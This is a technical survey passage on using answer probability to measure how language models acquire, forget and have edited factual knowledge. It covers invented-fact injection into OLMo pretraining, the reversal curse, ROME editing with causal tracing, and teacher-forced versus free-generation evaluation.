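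The more serious problem arises when the intervention changes the bias itself. Suppose researchers train a model further on biographies of people born in Paris, and then test it on a man whom the biographies never mention. The probability of "Paris" as his birthplace rises from 0.10 to 0.20, a shift of 0.69. The method that Cao and colleagues used to expose template bias, removing the subject, can serve as a control here:

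$$\Delta \log P(a \mid \text{subject, template}) - \Delta \log P(a \mid \text{template}).$$

If the probability of "Paris" without any subject has also doubled, from 0.04 to 0.08, its shift is also 0.69 and the difference between the two shifts is zero. The model has become more likely to complete "was born in" with "Paris" for anyone, and this man's score rose with the rest. If the probability without a subject had stayed at 0.04, the template's bias would have cancelled, and the rise would have to come from something specific to him, which could still be the spelling of his name.

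## Tracking how a model learns invented facts, and why probability is used

When researchers test a model on real birthplaces and capitals, they rarely know how often the training text stated each fact, or when it first appeared. Invented facts avoid this problem. If a researcher makes up a government of Mars and inserts a description of it into the training text, the model cannot have been trained on those facts earlier, and the researcher knows exactly which training steps include them.

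Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used this method in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They inserted passages about fictional entities into the pretraining of OLMo, an openly released language model, and scored 1,800 cloze prompts at every training step.

### Passages, probes and schedules

GPT-4 wrote the 120 passages in the style of Wikipedia. One describes the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars, with Zorgon as prime minister and Calidus as deputy. Each passage came with 15 cloze prompts, which the paper calls probes. Every probe ends in a short target phrase, and its score is the log-probability of that phrase.

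Five of the 15 probes copy a sentence from the passage. In one, Mars "underwent significant political reform under" Zorgon's leadership, and "Zorgon's leadership" is the target. Another five paraphrase those sentences but keep the target, so in the paraphrase of this example Mars "experienced substantial political transformation during" Zorgon's leadership. The last five test composition, which means combining information from several sentences. For example, the passage describes embassies on Jupiter's moons and then a treaty, and the target of one composition probe is the agreement that resulted from diplomacy with those moons.

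Some targets test knowledge better than others. For example, the target "Mars' inhabitants" follows a phrase about safeguarding somebody's welfare, so a model could guess it without having read the passage.

Chang and colleagues resumed pretraining OLMo on its original data from copies saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Every 100 steps, they replaced part of the batch, the text that the model processes in one step, with invented passages. Forty passages appeared ten times in the same words, another forty ten times with new wording each time, and the last forty once. Training then continued on ordinary text for 1,500 steps. Each schedule used different passages, so some of the differences between schedules could come from the passages themselves.

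### Effectivity and retainability

The log-probability of a target keeps rising for a few steps after the model has read the passage because OLMo's training uses momentum, which bases each change to the parameters on a running average over recent batches. A batch's weight in that average is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, so after 50 steps only $0.9^{50}$, or about half a percent, of it is left. Chang and colleagues therefore defined the peak as the highest log-probability in the 50 steps after an exposure.

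Let $\ell(t)$ be the log-probability of the target at step $t$, let $t_i$ be the step of the $i$-th exposure, and let $t_i^*$ be the step of the peak that follows. Effectivity is the gain from one exposure:

$$\text{effectivity}_i = \ell(t_i^*) - \ell(t_i).$$

This is a probability shift in which the intervention is a single reading of the passage. Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains $s$ steps after the peak that follows the last exposure, $N$:

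$$\text{retainability}(s) = \frac{\ell(t_N^* + s) - \ell(t_1)}{\ell(t_N^*) - \ell(t_1)}.$$

Suppose a passage appears once. The log-probability of the target is −9 before the exposure, −6 at the peak and −7.5 some time later. Effectivity is −6 − (−9) = 3, and retainability is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

A target that keeps half of its gain in log-probability keeps much less than half of its gain in probability. In this example, the probability rises from 0.00012 to 0.0025 and then falls to 0.00055. The target is still 4.5 times as likely as before the exposure, but it has kept only 18% of the probability it gained.

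Because effectivity takes the highest of 50 values, it will usually be positive even if the log-probability only fluctuates. The rises in the study were too sharp and too well timed to be explained by fluctuation, but fluctuation could inflate the small gains. When a passage has hardly raised the log-probability, the denominator of retainability is close to zero and the ratio can become huge, so Chang and colleagues removed outliers before averaging.

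### What happened after each exposure

The average log-probability jumped after each exposure and then fell until the next one, but by less than it had jumped, so the gains added up over ten exposures. Same-sentence probes gained the most and composition probes the least. The first exposure had the largest effect, and later ones had roughly equal effects.

Repeated wording produced larger jumps than new wording on all three kinds of probe, but these gains faded faster. By step 2,000, the two schedules had reached similar levels. With new wording, the gap between same-sentence and paraphrase probes almost disappeared.

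When Chang and colleagues plotted retainability against the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak, the points fell close to a straight line:

$$\text{retainability}(s_2) - \text{retainability}(s_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{s_2}{s_1}.$$

They call this a power law, although a straight line on such a plot shows logarithmic decay. A decay constant $a$ of 0.25 means the target loses a quarter of its original gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. The table gives the constants for the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens of pretraining, at OLMo's normal batch size of 2,048 sequences and at a reduced size of 128.

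| Schedule | Probe | Batch of 2,048 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Same sentence | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Repeated | Paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Repeated | Composition | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Paraphrased | Same sentence | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Paraphrased | Paraphrase | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Paraphrased | Composition | 0.15 | 0.26 |

At the normal batch size, gains from paraphrased text faded more slowly than gains from repeated text. Chang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why removing duplicate documents from training data improves models. But the advantage disappeared with the smaller batch, and for composition probes it was also absent in the model saved after 1.5 trillion tokens (the constants were 0.19 for paraphrased text and 0.16 for repeated text). These constants therefore only weakly support the explanation.

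Varied wording made a much larger difference in a later study that scored answers to questions. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts, one after another. When they trained each fact as the same statement in two formats, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly by the end. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46%. A further experiment showed that repetitive training on new facts disrupted the model's ability to answer questions about old ones, and that varied wording did not make a fact itself more durable. However the researchers had taught an earlier fact, the model retained about 8% or 9% of its answers when later facts came as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% when they came as varied examples.

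Effectivity, the gain from an exposure, was higher for OLMo with 7 billion parameters than with 1 billion, while the decay constants were similar (0.25 and 0.24 for same-sentence probes after repeated text). More pretraining did not raise effectivity, even when Chang and colleagues used the same learning rate for all three saved copies. They infer that models trained on more text learn more because they are exposed to more facts more often, not because each exposure has a larger effect.

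With the smaller batch of 128 sequences, the passage made up a larger share of the batch, effectivity was higher and forgetting was faster. If the fitted line for same-sentence probes after repeated text continues, the gain reaches zero after about 105 billion further tokens with the large batch but only 2.8 billion with the small one. Part of this 37-fold difference arises because a large batch contains 16 times as many tokens. In training steps, the figures are about 25,000 and 11,000. The small-batch runs also started with the optimiser's momentum reset, which may have affected the comparison.

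Chang and colleagues derive a "learnability threshold" from these lines. If a fact comes up again before the model has lost the gain from the previous exposure, the gains accumulate until the model can state the fact. If it comes up less often, the model never learns it, however long training lasts. This would explain why models know so little about obscure subjects.

Other work supports part of this account. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), the logarithm of a fact's frequency in OLMo's training text correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it correctly. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into pretraining from the start, and accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures.

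The evidence for a sharp threshold is weaker. The fitted lines reach zero about 25,000 steps after the peak, but Chang and colleagues observed only about the first 1,500. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) inserted false facts during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of texts) and found that forgetting was fast at first but then levelled off, even for facts presented only ten times. Frequency also does not fully determine which facts a model learns or keeps. *LMEnt* (2025) compared saved copies of models 20,000 steps apart and found that they had forgotten 5.2% of the facts whose subject and answer appeared together more than 1,000 times in between, and had newly learned 8% of those whose subject and answer appeared together ten times or fewer.

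### Why not count right answers?

Suppose a few exposures raise the probability of "Zorgon's leadership" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50. The log probability rises by log 200, or 5.3 log units. But if the model gives some other phrase a probability of 0.30, that phrase is still its top answer, so accuracy is zero before and after. A researcher who counted only right answers would conclude that the model had learned nothing, and could not measure the effect of a single exposure or how quickly that effect faded.

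The top answer can also change when the probability of the correct answer has not. *LensLapse* (2026), a tool for viewing a model's predictions during training, shows a small model completing "The capital of Japan is the city of". The probability of "the" rose steeply in mid-training and then fell, while that of "Tokyo" rose late and unevenly. When a common word like "the" loses probability, "Tokyo" can become the top answer without gaining any, and counting right answers would make it look as if the model had just learned the fact.

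Long answers make accuracy even less sensitive to gradual progress. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, where they examined claims that large models suddenly acquire abilities that smaller ones lack. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the tokens are independent, its chance of getting all $L$ tokens of an answer right is

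$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L.$$

For an answer of five tokens, suppose $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9 in successively larger models. Accuracy goes from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, which looks like a sudden gain although $p$ rose evenly. The answer probability is also $p^5$, so it follows the same curve. The log-probability, $L \log p$, rises steadily from the start, going from −3.5 to −1.8 to −0.5.

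Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. Accuracy on problems with long answers seemed to jump at the largest model size, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly as models grew. With more test problems, even the smaller models scored above chance. Earlier work had labelled some abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, as emergent. More than 92% of these appeared under just two measures, which were exact match with the right answer and picking the right option from a list.

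The following year, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced where the information disappears, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They began with the log-probability of the correct option in multiple-choice questions and converted it into accuracy one step at a time. At each step, they checked how closely each question's score correlated with the amount of computation used in training. On a set of science questions called ARC Challenge, the correlation for log-probability was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Converting the log-probability to a probability left rank correlations unchanged. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options reduced that share of questions to about 40%, and scoring each question as right or wrong reduced it further.

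Most of the damage therefore came when the wrong options entered the score, before the pass-fail step. If the correct option has a share of 0.4, the model is right when the other three have 0.2 each, and wrong when one of them has 0.5. The shares of the wrong options vary from model to model, and averaging over many questions does not cancel the effect.

Wrong options are still worth measuring despite this result. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues also found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as computation increases. Some of the smooth rise in the correct answer's log-probability presumably reflects growing fluency, since a better model gives all sensible answers more probability. The margin between the correct answer and a wrong one removes some of this shared rise but adds the wrong answer's fluctuations. It is therefore harder to predict than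 the log-probability alone, but it is a better measure of whether the model gives the correct answer more probability than the wrong one.

### Signal and noise

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of score in practice. It defines a test's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models, and its noise as how much one model's score varies near the end of training. It divides both by the average score. A test with a high ratio of signal to noise can distinguish models even if their scores vary slightly between training steps.

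They then replaced each test's usual score with bits per byte, the negative base-2 log-probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. The ratio, averaged over 30 tests, rose from 10.0 to 31.5. It rose from 27.9 to 61.8 on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems that small models mostly fail.

The change also led to better decisions about training text. Developers often train small models on several collections of text to choose one for a large model. Heineman and colleagues ranked 25 collections using models with 150 million parameters, then checked whether pairs of collections kept the same order with models of 1 billion. On TriviaQA, 68.3% of pairs kept their order with the usual scores, and 85.3% did with bits per byte. The average over all tests rose from 77.0% to 83.7%.

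Results were more mixed when predicting the score of a much larger model, with 13 billion parameters. Using bits per byte reduced the prediction error on 73% of the tests, but increased it from 3.5% to 18.6% on Jeopardy quiz questions and from 7.6% to 27.8% on the SQuAD reading test. These percentages refer to different scores, so they are not strictly comparable, but they show that a continuous score is not always easier to predict.

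A high signal-to-noise ratio also does not show that a test measures knowledge. If some of the 25 collections contained more quiz-style text, models trained on them could give quiz answers a higher log-probability because the style was familiar. The score would separate the models reliably, but part of the difference would come from familiarity with the style.

### Rises too small to change the output

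One objection to using probability is that users see only what the model writes. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50 makes no difference if the system always takes the most probable token, and little difference to a person who asks once. The rise may never matter unless something later increases the probability further. Chang and colleagues assume that accumulated gains eventually affect the output, but acknowledge that they did not test what OLMo wrote.

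The rise in probability matters when someone samples many answers. Over 100 attempts, it increases the chance of seeing the phrase at least once from 1% to 87%. It can also help predict the effect of further training, because a model that has gained 5.3 log units may need only a few more exposures to state the fact.

Continuous scores remove sudden jumps caused by pass-fail scoring, but some jumps come from the model itself. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two collections of exam questions improved only once the pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level. This was true of accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, a continuous measure of how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models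 on addition several times with different random starting points. The results fell into two clusters, even when the researchers replaced exact match with the loss on the worst-predicted token.

When a model forgets a fact, it can also stop giving the correct answer while the fact's log-probability stays above its original value. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of one standard statement of each fact, on a scale where 0 is its original value and 1 is its value just after training on the fact. This measure is close to retainability. After training on all twenty facts, there were 54 cases in which a fact taught by repetition no longer produced a single correct answer. In these cases, a median of 69% of the log-probability gain remained.

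This does not necessarily mean that most of the fact survived. If the original gain was 10 log units, keeping 69% of it means losing 3.1 units, which makes the statement 22 times less likely than at its peak. The score also covers the entire statement, so some of the remaining gain could reflect familiarity with its phrasing or with an invented metal name like "Zorvathine". Still, log-probabilities distinguish these cases from facts that the model had never read, while a count of right answers would score them the same.

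The log-probability of a statement is also a poor indicator of whether a model can recognise a fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight models on 150 invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm that a fact was true before they could supply the answer themselves. The training loss, which is the negative log-probability of the training sentences, often fell smoothly throughout, with no sign of when either ability appeared. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the log-probability of the original sentences fell along with the ability to supply the answers, but the ability to confirm them declined much less.

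### Reversed questions and random names

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) used log-probability to check whether a model that failed completely had still made some progress. In *The Reversal Curse*, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For others, the description came first. Each group had 30 facts, each written in 30 wordings, and the researchers tested the models with new wordings in both orders. The largest GPT-3 model answered the following percentages correctly.

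| Order in training | Tested in the same order | Tested in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

A score of zero could mean that the name had become more likely but not likely enough to be the top answer. To check, Berglund and colleagues gave the model descriptions from the facts written with the name first, and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. In three runs of the largest model, the correct name averaged −10.47, −19.49 and −10.87, and the random name averaged −10.28, −18.79 and −11.15. Across twelve runs with four model sizes, no statistical test found a difference.

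With only 30 facts per run, these tests could have missed a small effect. In one run, a gap of almost a full log unit was not statistically significant. But in eleven of the twelve runs the correct name scored slightly lower than the random one, so there is no sign of hidden learning in the reverse direction.

Without the random name, comparing probabilities before and after training could have wrongly suggested that the model had learned who directed the film. Suppose the log-probability of "Daphne Barrington" following the description rises from −16 before fine-tuning to −10.5 afterwards. This rise of 5.5 may not reflect learning about the film, because fine-tuning on dozens of invented names may make all of them more likely wherever a name fits. If a random name from the training set also rises by 5.5, the margin between the two names has not changed, so none of the rise is specific to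 Barrington.

Removing the subject from the prompt shows whether the template has come to favour an answer regardless of the subject, while testing a random answer shows whether training has made a whole group of answers more likely. The random answer should come from the same training text, because training would not have given the same general boost to a name the model has never seen.

The failure also means that a cloze score covers only one direction of a fact. Training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B from a context that contains A, but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that this does not directly reinforce the prediction of A from B. Models can easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so the failure concerns what training stores.

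Real facts showed a similar asymmetry. In one test, GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent from each pair, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues suspect that sentences like "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" are rarer than sentences in the other order, although they could not check GPT-4's training data.

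Later researchers found ways around the problem. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that adding a certain kind of example to the training data is enough for ordinary left-to-right models to answer reversed questions. But a model that answers in both directions may not store one fact that it can use either way. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that hide words and make the model fill them in using the text on both sides. Models succeeded on reversed questions only if training had made them predict the name itself, and their internal states suggested that they stored the two directions as separate entries. A rise in probability in one direction is therefore poor evidence about the other, even in a model that can answer in both.

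A random-answer control would also clarify Chang and colleagues' results, since they report only the log-probability of the correct target. Their passage about Mars mentions Zorgon many times, and after reading it, OLMo might give "Zorgon" more probability in any sentence about Martian politics. "Calidus's leadership" would make a good comparison, because Calidus is almost as prominent in the passage. If both phrases rose by 3 log units after "underwent significant political reform under", the model would have learned who was in the government, but not who led the reform.

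## Editing a single stored fact

A model editor is a method for changing one fact in a trained model without retraining it. Developers would like to correct errors this way, and researchers use edits to study where models store facts. To test an edit, researchers usually pick a new answer, often a false one, and check whether the edit has made it more probable than the old answer after a cloze prompt.

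Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), one of the best-known editors, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In their standard example, they edit GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also places the tower in Rome when asked about travelling to it from Berlin, and it suggests places in Rome when asked what is near the tower. On the project's website, Meng and colleagues use such examples to distinguish knowing a fact from saying it. A model that had only learned to repeat one sentence would not change its travel directions.

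### How ROME changes the model

GPT-J processes text in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which transforms the information at each token separately. ROME treats one matrix $W$ in a feed-forward module as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of activity that "Eiffel Tower" produces at its last token, and the value $Wk_*$ is what the module contributes to the model's prediction.

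ROME first computes the key by averaging over several short texts that end in the name. It then searches for a new value $v_*$ that raises the log-probability of "Rome" after the prompt. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the tower remains a tower. Finally, ROME changes the matrix so that the old key produces the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}.$$

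The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as intended. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T k$, which is small if $k$ has little in common with the tower's key. The Louvre's key is probably more similar to the tower's than a football player's is, so the edit is more likely to affect the model's output about the Louvre and could place it in Rome too.

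The search for $v_*$ optimises the same answer probability that researchers later use to test the edit. It stops after 20 steps, or earlier if the loss falls to 0.05, which requires a probability of about 0.95 for "Rome". A high probability after the editing prompt is therefore evidence that the optimisation worked, but only weak evidence that the model's knowledge changed.

### The CounterFact scores

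Meng and colleagues built a test called CounterFact to look for that further change. It has 21,919 records, each with a true answer and a false one for the editor to insert. Two scores use the editing prompt $x$ itself:

$$\text{efficacy score} = \text{share of edits with } P_{\text{after}}(a_{\text{new}} \mid x) > P_{\text{after}}(a_{\text{old}} \mid x),$$

$$\text{efficacy magnitude} = \text{mean of } P_{\text{after}}(a_{\text{new}} \mid x) - P_{\text{after}}(a_{\text{old}} \mid x).$$

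If an edit leaves "Rome" with a probability of 0.06 and "Paris" with 0.05, the efficacy score counts it as a full success, although the model would rarely write either. The edit adds only 0.01 to the magnitude. Unlike the margin, which subtracts log probabilities, the magnitude subtracts the probabilities themselves, so it barely changes when very small probabilities change.

The paraphrase score and magnitude apply the same formulas to two reworded prompts per record. The neighbourhood versions use ten prompts about other subjects for which the old answer is true, such as the Louvre when the edited fact is about the Eiffel Tower. The old answer should remain more probable than the new one on these prompts, so the score counts the cases where it does, and the magnitude is the old answer's probability minus the new one's.

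The table gives results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Scores are percentages and magnitudes are percentage points. Constrained fine-tuning limits how much each parameter can change, and MEND is a separate network trained to turn a correction into parameter changes.

| Editor | Efficacy score | Efficacy magnitude | Paraphrase score | Paraphrase magnitude | Neighbourhood score | Neighbourhood magnitude |
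|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | −4.8 | 24.7 | −5.0 | 78.1 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 98.8 | 87.9 | 46.6 | 40.4 | −6.2 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 91.5 | 48.7 | 28.9 | 70.3 | 3.5 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 70.9 | 65.4 | 12.2 | 37.9 | −11.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 97.9 | 96.4 | 62.7 | 75.4 | 4.2 |

All four editors have an efficacy score of at least 99%, so the useful comparisons are in the other columns. Fine-tuning carries over to most paraphrases but also changes many neighbouring facts. Constrained fine-tuning leaves most neighbouring facts unchanged but fails on about half the paraphrases. Only ROME does well on both measures. When the wording changes, ROME's score drops by less than four points, but its magnitude drops from 97.9 to 62.7 points. The new answer usually remains more probable than the old one, but by a much smaller margin.

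Text generated by the edited models supports the ranking. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him working with the physician Joseph Lister. It still called Robert Millikan an astronomer, an error it had also made before the edit. After the same edit with MEND, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist too. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME and constrained fine-tuning for 50 edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

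Some damage from an edit appears only in text the edited model generates. One ROME edit changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft. In one continuation, the edited model then described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office. The edit would have passed a cloze test about the developer, even though the model misidentified the product.

### Causal tracing and where facts are stored

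Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit with a method they call causal tracing. It also relies on answer probability, but the change it measures is temporary and leaves the parameters alone. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher records its internal states and the probability of "Seattle".
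2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle", which hides much of the information about the subject.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but replaces one internal state, at one token and one layer, with the copy from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there.

The effect of the state is the probability that its restoration brings back:

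$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(a \mid x) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(a \mid x).$$

Researchers now usually call the copying step activation patching. For the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one, according to Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one state near layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring the outputs of feed-forward modules at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention modules. They concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reaches the end of its name.

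Restoring a single module had a negligible effect, so the figures for modules come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once. *But is it really in Rome?*, a LessWrong investigation of ROME, points out that tracing therefore does not identify a single layer that contains the whole fact.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) had already used answer probability to search for stored facts in BERT. For each neuron in the model's feed-forward modules, they raised the activation step by step from zero to its normal value and added up the resulting changes in the probability of the correct answer. They kept the neurons with large totals across several wordings of the same fact, about four per fact. Switching these neurons off lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen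 only because they were highly active had almost no effect.

Dai and colleagues had selected the neurons for their influence on this probability, so the effect of switching them off partly reflects that selection. In a more independent test on web text, the neurons were far more active on sentences containing both the subject and the answer (0.485 on average) than on sentences containing only the subject (0.019). But components that influence a fact's probability are not necessarily good places to rewrite the fact. When Meng and colleagues used knowledge neurons to edit GPT-2 XL, the efficacy score rose only from the unedited model's 22.2% to 28.7%.

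Hase and colleagues found the same for causal tracing. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited each one at several layers. They measured success as the share of the possible rise in probability that the edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(a_{\text{new}} \mid x) - P_{\text{before}}(a_{\text{new}} \mid x)}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(a_{\text{new}} \mid x)}.$$

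If tracing located the fact, edits should work better at layers where restoration recovered more probability. The correlation between recovered probability and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at ROME's usual layer and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. This makes the result less striking, but Hase and colleagues found much the same with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, with other editors, and when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. Across these experiments, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the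 model gathers at other layers.

If "Rome" replaces "Paris" as the most probable answer, the edit may have overwritten the model's record of the tower's location, or it may have added a stronger signal elsewhere and left the record in place. The probability shift is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Other methods of locating facts may still help with editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) selected components to edit by studying how the model looks up facts. These edits held up better under paraphrase and in multiple-choice tests than edits to components selected by other methods.

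### When the model writes its own answers

Most later papers on editing use teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier tokens of the answer. They often report the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first:

$$\text{token accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[a_j = \arg\max_v P(v \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})\right].$$

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores predict how an edited model answers questions. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing collections, and edited models to correct their wrong answers. They then let the models write freely and had another language model judge the answers. Llama-2-7b-chat got 38.5% of the questions right on average across six editing methods, whereas earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96%.

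Little of this drop is due to new questions. On CounterFact, average success across editors and models was 96.5% with the usual method and 55.7% with free answers. On ZsRE, an older set of questions, it was 95.6% and 43.8%. Editors also differed widely with free answers. On CounterFact, ROME still succeeded 84% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, while GRACE, which stores edits in an added memory, dropped from nearly 100% to about 1%.

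To find the causes, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8b. The table orders their results so that each row adds one change to those above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, MEMIT is ROME's successor for editing many facts at once, and WISE, like GRACE, uses an added memory.

| Procedure | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
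| Teacher forcing, question alone, token accuracy | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| With an instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Model writes its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| A judge decides whether the whole answer is right | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

According to Yang and colleagues, teacher forcing raises a model's score because it stops early errors from spreading. Suppose the correct answer to who won the first Nobel Prize in physics is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with each name a single token. A model that predicts "Marie" first gets that token wrong, but under teacher forcing it then receives "Wilhelm", can easily predict "Conrad" and "Röntgen", and scores two out of three. Without teacher forcing, it would continue from "Marie" and get nothing right.

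The inflation therefore comes from giving credit for single tokens. Requiring every token of the answer to rank first under teacher forcing avoids it, because a model that passes this test will write exactly that answer if it always takes the most probable token. Using the probability of the whole answer also avoids it. Suppose the three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.99 and 0.99. Token accuracy is 67%, and the length-normalised score corresponds to a probability of 0.21, but the answer probability is 0.0098 because the product cannot exceed the first token's probability.

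Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*. The editor AlphaEdit scored 96.2% with teacher forcing and 78.0% without it. The unedited model scored 45.7% with teacher forcing but produced the desired answer only 18.1% of the time without it. Much of a high teacher-forced score can therefore come from tokens that were already predictable.

However, letting the model decide when to stop lowered ROME's score more than replacing teacher forcing with free writing did, by 22.7 percentage points compared with 7.9 in the table. With the question alone, the drops were 47.6 and 1.8 points. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another correctly gave April 1st as the answer to a question about April Fools' Day but added that the day "ends at noon on April 2nd".

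Newer papers have only partly adopted free writing. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes it a core measure. *HoReN* (2026) also lets the model use its own tokens but stops it at the length of the correct answer, so the test cannot detect later errors.

### Does a probability score test storage?

Defenders of probability scores can argue that free writing tests both whether a model has stored the new fact and whether it can turn its probabilities into a finished answer, a process called decoding. A model that keeps repeating Röntgen's name has stored the right fact but fails to stop. On this view, a probability score is better for finding out whether an edit changed what the model stores, because it leaves out decoding.

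The stopping results support this defence. With the question alone, ROME's answers were right 95.4% of the time when Yang and colleagues cut them at the correct length, but 47.8% when the model chose where to stop. Roughly half of the edits therefore produced the right answer and failed only because of the text that followed. Free answers can also be scored wrongly. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, examined tests that search the model's text for the expected answer. One edited model had to say where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked. It wrote about the Italian parliament and then that he was born in Rome, and the test counted "Rome" as correct.

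But decoding cannot explain all the failures. Adding a short instruction before the question reduced GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing. GRACE had raised the probability of the answer after one particular prompt, and much of the effect disappeared when the prompt changed.

In a more direct challenge, Gu and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then asked it to choose between its original answer, the new answer and "uncertain", which requires hardly any decoding. With the editor RLEdit, the log-probability of the new answer exceeded that of the old one by an average of 8.17, so the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as likely. Yet the model often failed to choose it. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance and conclude that the edits had not really replaced the old facts.

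That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because choosing from a list is a separate skill that an edit could damage. Testing the edited model on unedited facts in the same format would help show whether the edit damaged that skill or failed to change the fact. Even so, the result counts against treating a large margin as proof of a new belief, since a change in what the model knows should also affect which of the same two answers it chooses from a list.

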